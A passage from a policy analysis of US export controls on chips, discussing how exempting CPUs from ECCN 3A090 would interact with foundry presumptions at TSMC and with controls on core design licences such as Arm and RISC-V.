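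### Foundries and core designs

An exemption for American CPUs could also help Chinese designers get their own CPUs made abroad, depending on how BIS wrote it. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, and they cannot overcome the presumption just by showing that the chip is a CPU. If BIS excluded CPUs from 3A090 but left the foundry rules alone, foundries would probably still treat large Chinese CPUs as controlled. If BIS let foundries accept proof that a chip was a CPU, a Chinese company might be able to order a chip like the LX2 from TSMC, the world's largest foundry, in Taiwan.

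Exempting general-purpose processors would reverse a recent tightening. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that TSMC will stop some work for Chinese designers at 16 nanometres and below unless they get US licences. Most would have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. The effects reach beyond AI chips. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) describes a threat to chips for phones, televisions and cars.

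BIS could avoid the problem by stating in a CPU note that the note does not affect the foundry presumption. Chinese companies could then buy American CPUs but would find it hard to have competing ones made at TSMC. This would help Intel and AMD keep their customers, but it would give the Chinese government another reason to support domestic foundries.

If BIS restricts finished CPUs but lets Chinese companies license the designs of fast cores, those companies can build their own CPUs. CSET points out that most AI chips have their own instruction sets, the specifications that connect software to hardware, while nearly all CPUs use technology from Intel, AMD, Arm or a supplier of RISC-V designs. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone can use. CSET therefore recommends that BIS check whether existing rules cover these design licences and consider controlling them if not.

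If BIS exempted CPUs from 3A090, ECCN 3E002, a separate entry for microprocessor technology, would probably still cover many of the most advanced core designs. SIA notes a "considerable overlap" between 3E002 and the control on technology for developing 3A090 chips. Export controls already restrict some CPU designs. In December 2022, newspapers reported that Arm would not sell Alibaba its most advanced server core designs because it expected the US and British governments to refuse permission.

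BIS could reasonably exempt finished CPUs while keeping controls on core designs, since a buyer can use a design to make an unlimited number of chips. It could restrict a company's private RISC-V core design, but it could do little about the public RISC-V instruction set because the regulations generally do not cover published technology.

CSET made two other recommendations in case BIS keeps controlling CPUs. One was a warning sign to help foundries spot controlled CPUs that contain no high-bandwidth memory. The January 2025 presumption has largely made this unnecessary, because it applies to advanced logic chips with or without such memory. The other was a standard way to calculate a CPU's performance. BIS considered publishing a guide to its performance calculation in 2023 but decided that simpler wording in 3A090 would be enough. That wording is not enough for CPUs, because it still doesn't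 make clear which clock speed to use.
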